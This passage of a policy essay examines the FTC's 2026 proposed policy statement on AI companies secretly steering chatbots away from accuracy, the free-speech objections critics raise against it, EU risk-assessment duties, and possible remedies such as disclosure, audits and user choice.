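The third step could affect the chatbots people use at home. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on companies that manipulate their AI systems "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it and gave the public until July 31 to comment.

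The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not law. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and it is unusual to ask for public comment on one. The AI cases that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite from the FTC's record are about what products can do, not political steering. In one, a company claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

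### The FTC's theory

The FTC starts from its ordinary test for deception. A company breaks the law if it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects their choices. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer the technology allows.
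2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers, not answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards a goal that users did not request and would not expect defeats that expectation.
4. If the steering would matter to users, hiding it may be deceptive.

Under the FTC's proposed policy, companies would not be liable for making honest mistakes, blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The disclosure must be more prominent the further the product departs from what users expect.

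Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as objective but secretly instructs it to write weak leaflets for supporters of the immigration bill. The theory fits this case well. Suppose instead that the leaflets are weak because of one-sided training text that nobody at the company noticed. Supporters lose just as much, but the FTC's proposal addresses intentional steering, so it probably wouldn't apply. The second case may be common, since the political lean that Ceron and colleagues traced in an open model was mostly in place before post-training. The proposal could therefore miss much of the bias that audits have measured.

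It could also discourage attempts to fix bias. Phan and colleagues steered a model towards a goal that users had not set when they rewarded it for landing midway between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. One of the FTC's examples is a company that trains a model to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. To decide whether such a change distorts an answer or repairs it, the FTC would have to judge whether the original answer was right.

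### The case for the proposal

Supporters of these rules worry mostly about secrecy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that hidden influences on a model mislead consumers about how objective its answers are. The America First Policy Institute, which wants mandatory transparency, argues that Americans deserve to know what values companies build into the models they use.

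Experiments support the premise, since few of the people who used the slanted assistants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues noticed the slant.

Requiring disclosure also restricts expression much less than requiring neutrality would, because developers can still build what they like. A company could sell a chatbot that always argues for the bill, as long as it told people so.

FDD would go further and have companies label answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. It compares this to FTC guidance that people who endorse a product should disclose hidden connections to the seller. Companies could apply such a label without judging whether the source is right. Labeling is practical for pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web, but much less so for training text, where Waight and colleagues found state material mostly outside known government and news sites.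 The proposal also leaves out state-controlled media in friendly countries, which readers might equally want to know about.

Even a clear disclosure of bias may not protect people while they use the product. Naaman's team told participants that their writing assistant was biased, but the participants' views still shifted.

### Who decides what is distorted?

Groups that disagree about much else opposed the FTC's "ideological bias" proposal. In *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise legal group, warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". In *Comments of Free Press* (2026), Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, writing for a progressive media group, call the proposal viewpoint discrimination.

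Their shared objection is that the FTC cannot enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite a precedent from 2004, when a petition asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* made an even bolder promise of accuracy and fairness without political prejudice of any kind, and Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not have enforced that either.

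Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because making a useful chatbot requires choosing which answers to reward. A whole model, like a search engine's ranking, cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate" in the way a single statement can. The three groups also object that the FTC's examples of distortion, correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "so-called 'equity'", come from one side of a political debate. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. In a separate comment, Sayyed (2026) also finds that the FTC applies its disclosure principle selectively.

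Jindia and colleagues defend some of the steering that the FTC objects to. Training text can reproduce past discrimination, for example in housing or lending, and experts have long recommended correcting for it. Jindia and colleagues argue that this correction is civil rights practice, not deception. The dispute over Colorado's law is mostly about decisions in areas like housing and lending, so it has little bearing on how a chatbot writes a political leaflet.

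Some critics share part of the administration's goal. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that replacing many AI regulators with one does not help if the result still burdens expression.

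The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) questions whether companies promise as much as the FTC supposes. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Gab and Grok also warn of errors. These warnings are a good defense against a complaint about mistakes but a weak one against a complaint about deliberate slant, because a resident who has read that a chatbot can be wrong would not guess that its maker had designed it to argue against the bill.

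ICLE also expects competition to push companies to fix biased products, and cites a Google chatbot that the company quickly revised after public criticism of its ideologically charged errors. Those errors were easy to see, but users rarely notice omissions, so competition is much less likely to correct them.

US law generally lets the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC instead wants companies to confess that they put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. A company may believe that training its model to avoid stereotypes makes the model more accurate. It would then have to describe itself in terms it rejects, or guess how prominent a notice would satisfy the FTC.

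The proposal's vagueness would also count against it under Article 19. In a footnote that Szóka and colleagues quote, the FTC concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot avoid political subjects altogether.

This could happen even if the FTC never finalises the statement. Officials sometimes use the threat of enforcement to change what private companies publish, a practice known as jawboning. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court treated a state commission's non-binding warnings about books as unlawful censorship. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the FTC's proposal has already changed a model. Running the same audit before and after July 2026 could show whether the answers changed, but not why.

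The critics are right about broad promises such as "truth-seeking", but some narrower claims can be tested. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot helps both parties' supporters equally often, while its own tests show that it refuses one side three times as often. The FTC could prove that claim false by counting refusals, without taking a view of either party. ICLE and the three groups behind the joint comment accept that the FTC can act against false factual claims about AI products.

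### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The First Amendment protects speech from the government, so the FTC's power partly depends on whether a model's output is speech and, if so, whose. Szóka and colleagues hold that developers speak through their systems' answers. ICLE compares training a model to editing, because companies select the training text and set policies for the output.

The user could also be the speaker, which seems more natural for a leaflet, because the resident chose the cause, asked for the text and will hand it out. Users also have a right to receive information, which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF treat as independent of the speaker's rights. If so, a rule that changed a chatbot's answers could restrict its users' freedom even if the company had no speech rights in the output. A third view is that there is no speaker, because no person chose the words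 or knew what they would be.

Most of the rulings that critics rely on concern older technology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange the posts they show. It added that the government may not "un-bias" private expression the government considers biased. But a chatbot produces new text instead of arranging posts that people wrote. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that only "inherently expressive" functions qualify for protection, and questioned whether choices that a company leaves to AI would always qualify.

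In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), the plaintiffs accused a Chinese search engine of suppressing pro-democracy material in its results. A federal court in New York ruled that applying a state anti-discrimination law would interfere with the company's editorial discretion. If courts treat chatbots the same way, the First Amendment could protect a company that exports censorship by leaving out criticism of a foreign government, and users in the United States would have no remedy under state anti-discrimination laws.

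Courts have said little about chatbots' output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. The parties later agreed to settle. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Neither court decided whether the government may act against political slant in a chatbot's output.

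The answer matters less for a rule about advertising. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial choices. Commercial speech has weaker protection, and misleading commercial speech has none. That reply works for the false claim about equal refusals, but not for a claim that the FTC can test only by deciding which political answers are distorted.

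### Europe's risk assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 instead places special duties on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, or harm civic discourse and elections, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and approved researchers can apply for data. These duties can cover a language model that moderates posts on a very large platform or writes summaries for a very large search engine, but they do not automatically cover every chatbot.

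The AI Act of 2024 applies to models themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The official code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation but does not list political lean as a separate risk. The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote. A council's help desk chatbot is not intended to do that, even if its answers favour one side.

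Neither law lists disfavoured ideas or requires models to be politically neutral, so both are less dangerous to expression than a rule against particular views. But "negative effects on civic discourse" is almost as vague as "distortion". The easiest way for a company to reduce that risk may be to stop its chatbot from discussing elections. Freedom of expression is on the same list of protected interests, so the company should also count the help users lose as a harm. Because companies carry out these assessments themselves, outsiders need refusal rates and other results to check whether they have counted that harm.

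The Future of Free Speech's 2025 report ranks six jurisdictions by how well their laws protect expression in generative AI. The United States comes first and China last, with the EU, Brazil, India and South Korea in between. The ranking is useful for comparing legal protections, but it predates Executive Order 14365 and the FTC's proposal, so the United States' first place is not evidence that either protects expression. The ranking also covers only laws, so it does not capture refusals like those the Oversight Board found in American models.

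### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it could help expression | How it could restrict expression | Can current measurements support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint rules | Less slant, even for users with no alternative | Officials choose which views count as distorted | No |
| Purchasing conditions | Public services help all sides equally | Vendors may change the models they sell to everyone | Yes, for equal treatment on set tasks |
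| Disclosure | Users know what they are getting | Companies may have to describe their views in officials' terms | Yes, for facts and dated results; not for motives |
| Outside audits | They reveal patterns that no single user can see | A pass mark can turn one idea of balance into a rule | Yes |
| User choice | People can find help for their own case | People may choose a chatbot that always agrees with them | Partly |

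A viewpoint rule needs a correct answer to compare the model's answer with, and many political questions don't have one. The FTC's version would also require proof that a company steered its model on purpose, which tests of outputs cannot provide.

Purchasing conditions are easier to justify, because a government has to choose some model and owes all its residents a fair service. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the 2025 order may well be lawful for the models the government buys. But a condition that lists disfavoured ideas can still affect everyone else. R Street Institute argues that companies generally cannot make a separate version of a model for each of the fifty states. For the same reason, a vendor might sell its government version to the public.

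A council could avoid much of this danger by requiring equal treatment instead of approved views. For example, it could require that the finished product's refusal rates for leaflets supporting and opposing a bill differ by no more than five percentage points. An audit of the size calculated earlier could usually detect a larger gap. The contract would also need to require a minimum level of help, or a vendor could pass by refusing everyone. If the vendor applied the same condition to its other products, their users would lose little.

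Disclosure works best when it covers information that already exists, such as system instructions and the main sources of training text. In a survey cited by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 89% of participants wanted at least some openness about system instructions. Publishing them would expose an instruction to treat the government's bill leniently, but not a political bias the model learned from its training text. The Oversight Board has proposed that companies also tell users when government pressure has shaped an answer, which the instructions may not show.

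Mandatory test scores are harder to defend. The three groups consider current benchmarks too unreliable to require by law. Tests also define political bias differently, which is why the same models did well on Anthropic's test and poorly on the one by Phan and colleagues. A law requiring a single score would effectively impose one of these definitions. It would be safer to require any company that advertises its model as neutral to publish the test behind the claim, including the prompts and date.

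Outside audits are the option best supported by existing methods, and they don't restrict anyone's speech by themselves. Jindia and colleagues also prefer transparency and auditing to the FTC's approach. The protocol described earlier can already be used to compare finished products on the same requests, and governments could help by protecting researchers from terms of service that forbid automated testing. If officials then set a passing score for political balance, the audit would become a viewpoint rule.

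User choice depends on products differing and on people knowing how they differ. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes how some social media platforms have tried to be neutral while others, such as Bluesky and Truth Social, serve one political side. Chatbots could divide in the same way. Existing audits can show that some models differ, but most tested bare models, so they are a poor guide for choosing between finished products.

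Companies could also let people choose a style within one product. A resident deciding how to vote could ask for both sides, and one writing a leaflet could ask for the strongest honest case for the bill. The survey by Stray and colleagues supports giving each side a paragraph by default on contested questions, at least in the United States. Letting users choose a style for each task is better than having the model guess it from their politics.
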